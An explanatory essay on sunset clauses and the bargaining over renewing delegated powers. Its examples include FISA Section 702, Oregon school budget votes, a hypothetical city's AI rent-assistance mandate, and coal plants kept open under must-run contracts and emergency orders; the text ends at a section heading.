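# Renewing delegated authority when letting it lapse would cause a crisis

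## Delegated powers that expire unless they are renewed

Delegation means that one body gives another a power to exercise. For example, a parliament lets a security agency intercept messages, a regulator lets a company run a power station, and a customer lets a contractor keep its accounts. The delegator is the body that grants the power and can refuse to renew it. The delegate holds the power or does the work, and can be an agency, a firm, a plant or an AI system.

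A law usually stays in force until a later law repeals it. Some grants of power instead lapse on a set date, called a sunset, unless the delegator renews them. The practice predates the term, and Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020) finds it in English statutes by 1500. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) lists American and British examples, including laws on bankruptcy, immigration, riots and the import of Irish butter.

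### How a sunset turns inertia around

On paper, a temporary law differs from a permanent one only in that it ends unless the legislature renews it. Gersen argues that this difference matters a great deal because passing a law is much harder than blocking one.

The obstacles are easiest to see in the United States. Katyal (2004) points out in *Sunsetting Judicial Opinions* that even if 90 percent of the House of Representatives wants to change a law, the Senate can block the change, and a minority of senators may be able to do so by filibuster (prolonged debate that usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end). If a bill passes both chambers, the president can still veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

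Suppose that Congress has given an agency a power that 60 percent of the members of each chamber now dislike, but that the president wants to keep. If the power is permanent, the 60 percent can pass a repeal, but the power continues if the president vetoes it, because they lack the two-thirds needed to override the veto. If the power has a sunset, the president needs a renewal bill to keep it, and a majority in either chamber can end the power by voting the bill down. In the First Congress, during a debate over whether a law on import duties should expire, Elbridge Gerry argued that without a sunset the president or a single house could block a repeal. James Madison, who had proposed the sunset, won the debate.

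As far as Gersen can establish, none of this means that temporary laws take more or less political work overall than permanent ones. A permanent law takes one hard round of bargaining, and its supporters must then fend off attempts to repeal it. A temporary law is usually easier to pass, and few people will bother to attack it when it is about to expire anyway. But its supporters must then repeat the whole process of enactment to keep it, so the sunset shifts the political work to a known date and to whoever holds office by then.

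The Sedition Act of 1798 is a simple example of this mechanism. Congress passed it during a bitter quarrel between the Federalist and Republican parties, and it made certain statements critical of the government a crime. The act was written to expire on 3 March 1801, the last day of John Adams's presidency, and it did so without Congress having to pass a repeal and the president having to sign it. Letting it lapse was also easy because no public service had come to depend on it.

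### Repeal, reports and spending limits

A law expires on a date set in advance, whereas ordinary repeal requires a new decision, which a legislature can make at any time if it has the votes. Congress sometimes blurs the distinction by wording a sunset as a repeal that takes effect automatically on a future date. The Bankruptcy Act of 1800 had a five-year term, but it caused such outrage, partly because it seemed to favor merchants over farmers, that Congress repealed it after three.

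A duty to report or to hold a review is weaker than a sunset, because the powers continue even if the duty is neglected. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982), a survey by Common Cause, the American campaign group that did most to spread the idea, treated automatic termination as the feature that separates sunset from other kinds of legislative oversight. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 contained both devices. Most of its provisions were to expire after two years, extendable by six months, and Parliament had to review the Act's operation every six months.

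Limits on money are harder to classify. Some are effectively sunsets. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, and McMurtry (2002) notes in *Federal Sunset Proposals* that ending a program's budget authority after a set period is perhaps the most common way to force a decision about it. The US debt limit works differently because it caps how much the Treasury may owe and has no fixed expiry date. When the debt reaches the cap, Congress must vote to raise or suspend it, much as it must vote to renew an expiring power. But the laws that commit the government to spend remain in force, so if Congress refuses, the government still has to pay its bills but can't add to its debt to do so.

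### The case for sunsets

Alexander Hamilton gave an early version of the argument when he defended the two-year limit on army funding. He wrote that legislators would have to deliberate again and vote in front of their constituents, and that the opposition would have regular chances to warn the public. Gersen adds that a legislature acting just after a shock knows little and may be frightened, while a second decision some years later can draw on experience. The same reasoning was behind the sunsets in the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance and policing law that Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House, said the sunsets would let members see how well the new tools worked and how responsibly officials had used them. Kysar (2011) disagrees with the general claim, arguing that sunsets do not tend to give lawmakers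 better information or more flexibility.

The modern movement began with a complaint about vague laws. In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), the political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed a "tenure of statutes" act, under which, by the Ripon Society's account, any law that created a federal agency would expire after five to ten years. Lowi thought that Congress was giving agencies broad powers with hardly any instructions. *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy* (2013) summarizes his view that administrators then used their discretion in ways that depended more on relations between agencies and interest groups than on anything the public had chosen. A deadline would force Congress to rewrite the law in light of some ten years' use. In a letter written decades later, *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset*, Lowi insisted that he had never meant to shrink the government. He complained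 that Common Cause had "innocently" stolen the idea, given it a better name, and turned it into a campaign for efficiency.

The campaign's first success was in Colorado, where Governor Richard Lamm signed the first state sunset law on 22 April 1976. *Sunset Laws* (Licata, February 1977) describes how it worked. The law scheduled 39 licensing and regulatory bodies, which oversaw trades from barbers to hearing aid dealers, to terminate over six years. The legislature could continue any of them for another six years. First, each house had to hold a public hearing at which the agency bore the burden of showing that the public needed it, and legislators had to weigh nine listed factors. An agency that won no extension had one more year to close its affairs, and it could keep seeking an extension during that year.

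Supporters of sunset worried that regulators come to serve the industries they police. In the late nineteenth century, the lawyer Richard Olney had advised the railroads to stop opposing the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated them, because in time it would come to share their views. Supporters hoped that a regular threat of abolition would expose such arrangements. Licata also took the objections to sunset seriously. An agency that does its job aggressively makes enemies, and a single powerful legislator might be able to abolish it near the deadline. Legislators might also trade votes to save their favorite agencies, or routinely renew every agency because they were short of time at the end of a session.

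The idea spread fast. McMurtry counts 36 states with some form of sunset law by 1982 (a Common Cause survey that year counted 35). Many were general sunset laws, which the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes from an expiry date in a single statute. In Texas, the usual example, a standing commission reviews state agencies in rotation. Each agency evaluates itself, the commission's staff separately analyze its performance, cost and necessity, and public hearings follow. In 1978 the US Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill that would have required a review of most federal programs at least once every ten years, but the House never voted on it.

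Results were mixed. According to one count that Katyal cites, states terminated one in five of the agencies they reviewed and modified one in three. Texas reported 44 abolitions between 1978 and 2001. Yet by 1990, according to a study that McMurtry quotes, 12 of the 36 states had stopped using the procedure because it cost too much, attracted heavy lobbying from vested interests and closed fewer agencies than its backers had expected. The abolitions are also weak evidence of whether a state could end something large. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen cites, thought that only trivial regulations had been ended, and that those would probably have been ended anyway.

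### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has perhaps the highest-stakes sunset in recent American law. It allowed US intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners whom they reasonably believed to be abroad, with the compelled help of phone and internet companies in the United States. It removed FISA's ordinary requirement that the government show a special court probable cause to believe that each target is a foreign power or its agent. As the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence instead submitted procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collected. The court could approve the whole program for up to a year, and the agencies then picked their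 targets without returning to it. NPR's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* puts the number of foreigners targeted at hundreds of thousands a year, and reports the government's claim that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the material.

The main controversy is that Americans' messages enter the collection when they communicate with a foreign target, and officials could search the collection for those messages without a warrant. Congress enacted the section in 2008 with an expiry date, set a new date at every renewal, and made most of its changes to the law when renewing it, which is roughly what advocates of sunsets would have hoped for. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026. The court could approve a year's surveillance under the statute, but only Congress could extend the statute.

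### AI mandates

An AI mandate is standing authority for an AI system to decide or act within a defined area without getting approval each time. Suppose a city lets an AI system decide applications to renew rent assistance, up to a set monthly sum, for two years. The system checks each applicant's income against payroll records and grants or refuses the application, and the city pays the approved ones without a caseworker's signature. The city is the delegator, the AI system is the delegate, and the sunset falls at the end of the second year.

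An AI assistant in the same office, by contrast, summarizes a file or drafts a letter when a caseworker asks for it, and the caseworker still makes the decision. The difference is whether a person has to act before the decision takes effect, since both systems might run on the same underlying model and be equally capable. But if the caseworker signs hundreds of drafts a day without reading them, the office may depend on the assistant about as heavily as if it had a formal mandate.

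A lapse would also have different effects in the two cases. If the city withdraws the assistant, its caseworkers still have the authority to decide and presumably some practice at it, whereas a lapse of the AI mandate returns the authority to a city that may no longer employ anyone who can do the work.

### When refusal is not a real option

Sunset clauses work only if legislators can believably refuse to renew, and some supporters saw in the 1970s that this would not be true of every agency. James Thompson, the governor of Illinois, endorsed the principle but thought that some of the largest agencies should not face review. He said that terminating the Department of Corrections "would be unrealistic". A state has to keep running its prisons after a deadline passes, whereas it can manage without a board that licenses hearing aid dealers.

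A power doesn't have to start out that important to become hard to end. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) describes a subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem, then grew in size and scope until it was very difficult to repeal. A sunset should overcome this kind of inertia, but here the inertia built up around a temporary measure.

Shortly before Section 702 lapsed, the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quoted Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee: "We couldn't go without 702 for that six months." The page is partisan and was meant to embarrass Warner's colleagues into voting for renewal. But a legislator who shares Warner's view can still formally withhold the consent the law requires, even though he has already ruled out what would follow if he did (the reversion point).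 It is then unclear what his vote on renewal decides.

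## How the cost of a lapse decides the terms of renewal

A legislator who has ruled out a lapse, as Warner had, can still try to bargain over the terms of renewal. How well he does depends on who writes the proposal and how bad a lapse would be. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) sets out the standard model of such bargaining.

### Take it or leave it

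Romer and Rosenthal wrote about local votes on public spending. An official they call the agenda setter, perhaps a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and residents can only vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a level the law fixed beforehand, called the reversion point. The setter knows what the voters want and asks for the largest budget a majority will accept.

Suppose the typical voter would like the town to spend $100 per resident, and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If a no vote means spending $80, the voter will accept anything up to $120, so the setter proposes $120. If a no vote means spending nothing, the voter will accept anything up to $200. The voter's preferences are the same in both cases, but the setter gets $80 more in the second because the alternative is worse. If rivals could put their own budgets on the ballot, $100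 would win and the reversion point wouldn't matter.

In one of the paper's examples, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge, which means demolishing the old one. The worse the old bridge is, the more money the department can get for the new one, even though in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge wouldn't depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve the department's budget even though they would all prefer a smaller one.

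### A worked example

When a power comes up for renewal, the two sides may disagree about money, how wide the power should be, and how closely anyone should check its use. We can put all of these terms on one scale, where 0 is the delegator's ideal and 10 is the delegate's, and suppose that each side loses one point for every step away from its ideal. Each side also has a lapse cost, which is what it loses if the power ends at its deadline. The delegator's lapse cost is L.

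In the city whose AI system decides applications for rent assistance, the firm that supplies the system drafts the renewal contract, and the city can only sign or refuse. I'll assume for now that a lapse would cost the firm 10, so it would accept any terms to avoid one. At the first renewal, the city still employs enough caseworkers to take the decisions back, and a lapse would cost it 2. The city will sign at any terms up to 2, so the firm asks for 2. (Like Romer and Rosenthal, I'll assume that an indifferent party says yes.) A few years later, the caseworkers have left, a lapse would delay tenants' rent, and the cost of a lapse to the city has risen to 6. The firm now asks for 6, and the city signs, though the system may work no better than before and the city would still prefer terms of 0.

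The terms also depend on who drafts the contract. If the firm would lose 7 from a lapse, it will accept anything within 7 steps of its ideal, so a city that drafts the contract offers 3. If the city would lose 6 and the firm 7, any terms from 3 to 6 leave both sides at least as well off as a lapse would, and whoever makes the offer chooses the end of that range it prefers. If the city would lose only 2 and the firm 7, the city won't go above 2 and the firm won't go below 3, so the power lapses. Agreement is possible only if the two losses add up to at least 10.

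### When a sunset backfires

Suppose the city had granted the power permanently, at terms of 5. Any change to the terms would hurt either the city or the firm, and the side it hurt would refuse, so the terms would stay at 5 and the city would lose 5.

If the power has a sunset and the firm makes the offer, the city loses L whether it refuses and suffers the lapse or signs terms that are equally bad. Without a sunset, it would lose 5. The sunset therefore helps the city if L is below 5, makes no difference if L is 5, and hurts the city if L is above 5. If L is 8, for example, the city signs and loses 8, which is 3 points more than it would have lost without a sunset.

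Delegators choose sunsets early, when few people rely on the new power and L is low, so a sunset seems worthwhile. L may be much higher when the deadline arrives years later, so the clause can do harm at the third renewal even if it helped at the first.

A delegator that makes the offer itself is usually safer. In the example above it got terms of 3, which is better than 5, but that was because the firm had a lot to lose. A contractor with plenty of other customers might lose only 3 from a lapse and would then refuse anything below 7. A city with an L of 8 would have to offer 7, even though it wrote the contract.

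Romer and Rosenthal raised this problem at the height of the sunset movement. They discussed a 1976 Senate bill that would have required Congress to reauthorize federal programs at least every five years, after reviewing each from a base of zero. Most critics worried about the amount of reviewing, or disliked the idea that funding for national defense or the federal courts could drop to zero in the meantime. Romer and Rosenthal added that the bill might strengthen the agencies it was aimed at. If committees were swamped with reviews, or distracted by a crisis such as Watergate, they might let an agency write its own proposal, and a majority would then approve a high budget because it couldn't accept zero. They suggested that for important programs a reversion point above zero would control spending better. They offered this as speculation beyond their formal results, and it depends on the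 agency, or legislators who favor it, controlling the proposal.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered a way to test the model. Each school district could raise a base amount of tax without asking voters. This base depended on the district's spending in 1916, plus 6 percent growth a year, and voters had to approve anything above it every year. The base was large enough to run the schools in some districts but close to nothing in many others. Superintendents couldn't change what their predecessors had spent in 1916, so the reversion point didn't depend on current budgets. If the model was right, districts with low bases should have spent more than similar districts with high ones.

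Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. They controlled for family income, the local tax cost of school spending, the number of students per family and state aid, and estimated that a district couldn't keep its schools open if its reversion level was below about $211 per student. The average first proposal was $957. Districts just below the threshold proposed 14.3 percent more than districts just above it, though the standard error is compatible with a difference of anywhere from roughly 4 to 25 percent. In some districts, schools closed for several months after voters refused to pass a budget.

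The results fit the model less well above the threshold, where a 10 percent higher reversion went with proposals about 2 percent higher. The simple model predicts lower proposals. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) had added uncertain turnout to the model, and Ladha and colleagues note that a higher reversion can then raise or lower proposals. Because the extended model allows both results, neither result is much evidence for it. The Oregon data are therefore better evidence that the threat of closure raised spending than that every small change in the reversion point did.

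Voters also seem to have overestimated the harm a refusal would do. Ladha and colleagues found that people voted almost as if state aid to their schools didn't exist. The aid averaged $229 per student, above the $211 threshold, so if voters had counted it, nearly every district would have looked able to keep its schools open. In the worked example, L is the harm the delegator believes a lapse would cause, and here the officials who could have corrected that belief benefited from not doing so.

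Rejecting the first budget did little to get voters a smaller one, although a district could hold several votes in a year. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. After a first defeat, 16 of the 42 districts proposed the same budget again, 3 asked for slightly more, and only 10 cut their request by more than 2 percent.

Voters may pass a budget they had just rejected because more supporters turn out or because some opponents change their minds. Ladha and colleagues cite Rubinfeld's survey study of a Michigan district where a rejected budget passed at a second vote. Turnout rose at that vote, particularly among women with school-age children, who tended to support the budget. Some Oregon districts had fewer "no" votes the second time despite higher turnout, so some people may have changed their minds as closure came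 nearer.

A later change in Oregon's rules probably provides the best evidence. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) studied the years from 1987 to 1990, when the state gave districts a "safety net". If voters rejected a budget, the district could still spend at least as much as it had the year before, in dollars unadjusted for inflation. They found that this sharply limited officials' ability to use the reversion point as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets. Because the reversion point changed within the same state, the result is harder to attribute to lasting differences between rich and poor districts.

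The power to set the agenda seems to work better in large school districts than in small ones. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* reports that in Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986, large districts used low reversion budgets and implicit threats of closure to get more money than voters wanted to spend. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found a similar pattern in 544 New York districts in the 1975–76 school year. Large districts behaved more as if they wanted the biggest possible budget, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

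### Threats that nobody believes

The delegator could also make a threat. Suppose the city announces that it will refuse any terms that would lose it more than 2, even though a lapse would lose it 6. The firm proposes 5 anyway. The city must choose between losing 5 and losing 6, so it signs. The firm can work this out in advance, so the announcement makes no difference.

Economists call a version of this problem the soft budget constraint. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term for state firms in socialist economies, which could keep making losses because they expected the government to rescue them. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin later showed how a lender who cares only about money can also end up rescuing a losing project. Suppose a bank lends $10 million to a project that turns out to be slow. The bank can't recover the money, but if it lends another $10 million, the project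 will finish and pay back $13 million. Had the bank known this at the start, it would have refused, since it ends up spending $20 million to get $13 million. But once it has spent the first $10 million, lending again leaves it $3 million better off than walking away. A borrower with a slow project can foresee this and apply for the loan anyway.

The threat of expiry should make a delegate behave well during its term, but the threat is weak if a lapse would hurt the delegator too much. A delegate that expects renewal anyway has less reason to keep costs down or fix what a review might find, and it has a reason to become harder to replace. The delegator could make its threat believable by reducing the harm it would suffer from a lapse, which is the purpose of wind-down periods and fallbacks.

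Oregon's superintendents never had to decide to punish the voters, because the schools ran out of money when a budget failed. A sunset can help a delegate in the same way, since the power ends on the set date without the delegate having to decide to stop work. When a lapse would badly hurt both sides, each may try to use the deadline against the other, as the parties in Washington have done with the debt limit.

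### Expiring and permanent spending

American budget law has something close to both a permanent power and one with a sunset. Spending on Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people, continues under a standing law until Congress changes it, while most military spending needs a new appropriation every year. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) compares the two arrangements in a model where two parties repeatedly divide a fixed budget.

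In each period, one party proposes how much to spend on a public good that both value and how much each party gets for its own purposes, and the other party accepts or refuses. Under the expiring rule, a refusal means no spending at all (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan 2012, the working-paper version). This is so bad for the responding party that it accepts any offer, so the proposer pays for only as much of the public good as suits it and keeps the rest. Under the permanent rule, the last agreed level of the public good continues after a refusal, so the responding party can block a cut. The proposer may also set the level higher than it would otherwise like, to protect itself in case the other party makes the next offer.

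*Public good bargaining under mandatory and discretionary rules* (Duffy and Kim, 2023) tested the model on 150 students, who bargained in pairs over 100 points. In the main comparison, one player in each pair would ideally put 40 points into the public good when proposing, and the other would put in 25. The pair's total benefit would be largest at 65. In theory, spending under the expiring rule should switch between 40 and 25 as the players take turns in power, while under the permanent rule it should rise to about 64.6 and stay there.

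In both Oregon and this model, a low reversion point lets the proposer get what it wants. It raised public spending in Oregon because the superintendents wanted more money for schools, but a reversion point of zero lowers spending in this model because the parties want to keep money for themselves.

Bowen and colleagues find that permanent programs can leave both parties better off in expectation when power changes hands often and the parties care enough about the future and don't value the public good too differently. The result supports the idea that an expiry date can weaken whoever has to respond to the offer, but it is about spending and doesn't show that a surveillance power or an AI mandate should be permanent.

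The students behaved partly as the theory predicts. Responders accepted 89 percent of offers under the expiring rule, when refusal left them with nothing, and 77 to 79 percent under the permanent rule. Accepted offers put an average of 47 points into the public good under the expiring rule and 57 under the permanent rule. But responders still refused about one offer in nine under the expiring rule, and proposers kept 41 points for themselves, when the theory predicted 67, and gave responders 11, when it predicted none. Duffy and Kim attribute the proposers' restraint mainly to concerns about fairness. A real delegate may also stop short of demanding the worst terms the delegator would accept, although students playing for about $24 each are weak evidence of how an agency or a large firm would behave.

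Permanent programs, however, are hard to adjust when needs change. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studies parties whose views of the right spending level change over time. Suppose both parties expect a program to need $80 million this year and $50 million next year. They can make $50 million permanent and add $30 million that expires after a year. If they reach no new agreement next year, spending falls to $50 million, which is already the right amount, so neither party can use the deadline to demand something else. The paper finds that sunsets with well-chosen dates can achieve the same result over longer periods. An expiry date is much less dangerous when a sensible level of spending continues after it than when all spending stops.

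### What the model leaves out

The worked example treats the delegator as one person, but a legislature has many members with different lapse costs. Romer and Rosenthal included many voters and showed that the voter whose support decides the outcome can change as the reversion point changes. But their voters act separately, without trading votes or building coalitions. Legislators can sometimes amend a renewal bill or offer their own, which weakens whoever wrote the first version. A proposer who can grant or withhold favors, though, may get a member to accept terms worse than a lapse.

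The simple model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's lapse cost. If they did, a power would never lapse when some terms suited both sides. In practice, a delegate might think L is 6 when it is 4, ask for 6, and lose a power that both sides wanted to continue. Forty-two Oregon districts lost their first vote, some perhaps because of such mistakes. But a superintendent who knows he can try again may also ask for too much on purpose.

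Reputation also matters, because many delegators renew with the same delegate repeatedly. If a lapse would cost a city 6, refusing terms of 6 leaves it no worse off than accepting them, so even a small chance of better terms later makes refusal worthwhile. A firm that thinks the city might refuse would ask for somewhat less than 6, perhaps 5. But if the city has signed every previous contract, the firm has little reason to expect a refusal.

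## Testing whether something is indispensable: power plants kept from closing

In the worked example, the city knew that a lapse would leave it 6 worse off, but a real delegator has to estimate that loss, often from figures the delegate supplies. The claim "we can't do without it" is also easy to make and can mean several things.

Calling a delegation indispensable may mean that the function can't stop, because tenants need someone to decide on their rent assistance. It may mean that nobody can replace the delegate, because no other firm could do the work and the city has no caseworkers left. Or it may mean that the city needs the legal power itself, here the AI mandate. Any of these can be true without the others. Tenants may be unable to wait a week for their rent assistance even though two rival firms could take over by Monday. The city may have no alternative to its supplier and still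 not need the mandate, because it could hire a few people to check and sign the system's recommendations. Supporters of a renewal often prove that the function matters, which is usually easy, and then argue as if they had also proved the other two claims.

At the deadline, a lapse would do as much harm to a city that let its caseworkers go as to one that could never have hired any. But the first city could have avoided the problem, and if it renews without hiring anyone, it will have the same problem at the next deadline.

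Electricity is a good subject for testing claims that something is indispensable. Almost everyone agrees that the power should stay on, and engineers can model a grid without a particular plant to see what fails.

### How a must-run contract works

In much of the United States, the owner of a power plant can decide to close it but must first notify the regional grid operator, which runs the transmission network and the wholesale electricity market. PJM Interconnection is the grid operator for Maryland, Washington, D.C., and all or part of a dozen other states.

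PJM then studies the grid without the plant. According to a memo by the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's utility customers, PJM checks whether each area has enough local generation, and enough capacity to bring power in, to meet future demand even when various plants and lines are out of service. It looks for problems such as a line carrying more current than it can safely bear or a voltage outside its safe range. If PJM finds none, the plant can close. If it finds any, it works out which new lines and equipment would fix them and asks the owner to keep the plant open until those are ready.

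The contract for this is a reliability-must-run (RMR) agreement, which the owner can turn down. An owner that accepts can take a standard rate based on avoidable costs or ask the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for a rate that covers the whole cost of running the plant. Electricity customers pay in either case. FERC is the delegator, since it can refuse the contract or an extension, and the owner is the delegate. The contract has both an end date and a planned exit, because the plant should close once the new lines are in service.

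The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, looks for substitutes more deliberately. When its study finds that a plant due to close is still needed, ERCOT invites offers of "must-run alternatives", which can be other generators, batteries or customers who agree to cut their use. San Antonio's city-owned utility, CPS Energy, planned to close three old gas units at its Braunig plant in 2025, but ERCOT found that it needed the power until new lines could relieve a bottleneck south of the city. ERCOT contracted to keep only the largest unit and arranged to replace the other two with 15 mobile generators that a Houston utility had been leasing.

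### Brandon Shores and Wagner

Talen Energy told PJM in April 2023 that it would close the two coal units at Brandon Shores, south of Baltimore, and in October that it would close two units at H.A. Wagner, the oil-fueled plant next door. Together the four can produce 1,975 megawatts. Talen wanted to close them by the end of May 2025. PJM found that the grid would break its reliability limits without them, and FERC approved contracts to keep them open until 31 May 2029, when PJM expected to have finished the replacement lines.

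PJM repeated the test in 2026. In *Brandon Shores 1&2 and Wagner 3&4 Deactivation and RMR Discussion* (2026), Mark Sims, a PJM planning manager, reported that the grid would still fail it in May 2029. The lines and equipment that PJM ordered in response to Talen's notices should be ready in December 2028, five months before the contracts end. But eight larger projects, approved in December 2023 and February 2025, must now also be finished before the plants can close. One is due before the contracts end, two in the month after, four during 2030, and one in December 2031.

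PJM concluded that it needed the plants through 2030, and FERC approved a two-year extension in August 2026, as WMAR's *Federal commission extends operation of Brandon Shores, Wagner power plants* reports. The extension ends seven months before the last line on the list is due. The Baltimore Banner finds hints in PJM's filings that PJM may need the coal plant beyond 2031.

Some of this is ordinary delay. *Maryland's last coal plant likely to get another extension* (Condon, 2026) quotes Sims on trouble with land, permits and supplies, and reports that the cost of one project has doubled to about $1.5 billion. PJM's spokesman also pointed to "unprecedented" growth in demand and to the closure of other plants. David Lapp, head of the Office of People's Counsel, says the growth comes from data centers, almost all of them outside Maryland, and that PJM should consider telling some of them that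 they can't connect yet. If PJM can do that, whether it "needs" Brandon Shores depends partly on a choice about whom to serve.

The dependence may have been avoidable, although closing the plants in 2025 would probably have been reckless given PJM's study. WMAR reports a Sierra Club estimate that the coal plant will now run for 11 years after Talen first announced that it would stop burning coal there, which puts that announcement in about 2020. Talen gave formal notice only about two years before it wanted to close, and some of the lines take far longer than that to build. The Sierra Club argues that, before any owner gives notice, PJM should look for places where losing one plant could cause a blackout.

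In 2024 the Sierra Club also commissioned an analysis showing that batteries, together with upgrades to existing lines and some smaller changes, could help offset the need for Brandon Shores. PJM called the idea "technically non-viable as a standalone solution", which doesn't quite address a proposal that included line upgrades. A bill to study batteries at the site passed Maryland's House that year but stalled in its Senate. The Republican leader in the state Senate argues instead that Maryland pushed out its old plants before it had replacements. On either account, someone could have started on a substitute sooner.

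### Paying a plant that the grid needs

Even a sound finding that a plant is needed doesn't determine how much its owner should be paid, and here the bargaining looked a lot like Romer and Rosenthal's model. Talen first asked for about $216 million a year for the two plants. FERC's trial staff calculated that a rate based on the plants' costs would be $97.3 million. Talen and most of the other parties settled on $180 million. FERC approved the settlement after Talen warned, in a letter quoted in Michael Phillips's newsletter article *Paying Twice*, that rejecting it would mean "the permanent deactivation of the Wagner facility" before the new lines were ready.

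Barchart's *Talen Energy, Other Parties Reach Reliability Must Run Settlement Agreement*, a copy of Talen's own announcement, lists the state's utility regulator and the Sierra Club among the parties to the settlement. FERC thought other benefits made up for the higher price. It didn't adopt the staff's figure, which was expert testimony.

The extension is harder to defend at the same price. In its protest to FERC, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) points out that the staff's rate of $97.3 million a year already included enough to write off the plants' remaining value by May 2029. After that, customers will have paid for the plants, and the main remaining cost is fixed operation and maintenance, which another staff witness put at $67 million a year. Talen still asked to keep charging $180 million a year, with increases for indexing and a new list of repair projects without cost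 estimates. Over six years the payments come to $1.08 billion, nearly $500 million more than under the staff's rate. However, customers now get a credit for the plants' value in PJM's capacity market, where PJM pays plants to be available in future years, and Lapp told Condon that the credit could offset some or all of the annual charge.

The Office also told FERC that reviewing the price would not risk a blackout. If Talen pulled out, the Energy Department could use Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to order that the plants keep running, and Talen would still receive reasonable compensation. An emergency power can therefore help a delegator by preventing the delegate from using the threat of leaving as leverage.

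### Emergency orders for the Campbell plant

Section 202(c), which dates from 1935, lets the energy secretary order plants to run in an emergency such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of generation. Between 2000 and mid-2025, the department used it for 20 events, 11 of them caused by weather, according to a Congressional Research Service count in POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026). POWER's own log lists 43 orders and extensions between May 2025 and the start of April 2026. Some dealt with storms or heat, but others stopped plants from retiring, and the grid operators hadn't asked for the first of those orders.

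The longest series of orders concerns J.H. Campbell, a 1,420-megawatt coal plant in western Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, announced in 2021 that it would close the plant on 31 May 2025, 15 years before the end of its design life, and bought a 1,200-megawatt gas plant. The state and MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, approved the closure, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan coal power plant, set to close more than a year ago* (2026). Eight days before the closing date, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. He has since renewed the order six times. The latest renewal runs from 15 November 2026 to 12 February 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026).

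Consumers put its net cost at $259 million through June 2026, after subtracting $239 million in revenue from MISO's market. The figure had reached $303 million by the end of September, according to UA.News' *US DOE issues seventh order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026), citing the website Electrek. The company wants to recover the money from customers in Michigan and ten other states.

Wright set out his evidence in August in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026). Michigan has lost about 2,700 megawatts of coal capacity since 2020. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, considers MISO at high risk of shortfalls over the next five years because new supply isn't keeping up with data centers' demand and plant closures. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, MISO declared an energy emergency, and Campbell ran at more than 650 megawatts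 every day, according to T&D World's *U.S. Secretary of Energy Renews Emergency Order* (2026). Wright has claimed that keeping coal plants open probably saved hundreds of lives.

These are serious concerns, but most of them are about the region rather than the plant, and some of the evidence in the order weakens them. MISO reported that offers of new capacity were growing faster than demand, and NERC's latest winter assessment put the region at normal risk in 2026 and elevated risk in 2027. Campbell generated 1.43 million megawatt-hours from January to May 2026, about 28 percent of what it could have produced at full power. This output proves that MISO used the plant, but the order doesn't show that MISO needed it during the storm, because it doesn't calculate whether supplies would have run short without those 650 megawatts.

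A regional shortage is also a weaker reason to keep a particular plant than the local failures PJM found around Baltimore. If the whole Midwest is short of power, a new plant, imports or paying factories to use less could all help. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) reports that PJM's July 2026 capacity auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement, which is strong evidence of scarcity in PJM's own region. Almost any working plant there is therefore valuable, but the shortage doesn't make any particular one irreplaceable.

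Wright's best argument, made in a footnote, is that a closed coal plant is hard to reopen because its workers leave and its contracts and permits end, and harder still once the owner starts taking it apart. A mistaken closure might therefore be impossible to undo in time, while a mistaken extension mostly costs money and adds pollution. This is a good reason for one extension while someone repeats the grid study, especially since MISO had approved the closure before some of the recent growth in demand. But the argument is just as strong at every later deadline. Wright expects the shortage to last for years, and the order doesn't name a line or plant whose completion would let Campbell close.

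The order has a useful safeguard that bars Campbell from counting as a capacity resource, so MISO can't include the plant when it works out whether it has enough supply for future years. This makes the extension more expensive, because customers have to pay for other capacity too, but it keeps the region's planners from relying on a plant that is supposed to stay open for only 90 days.

### The challenge in court

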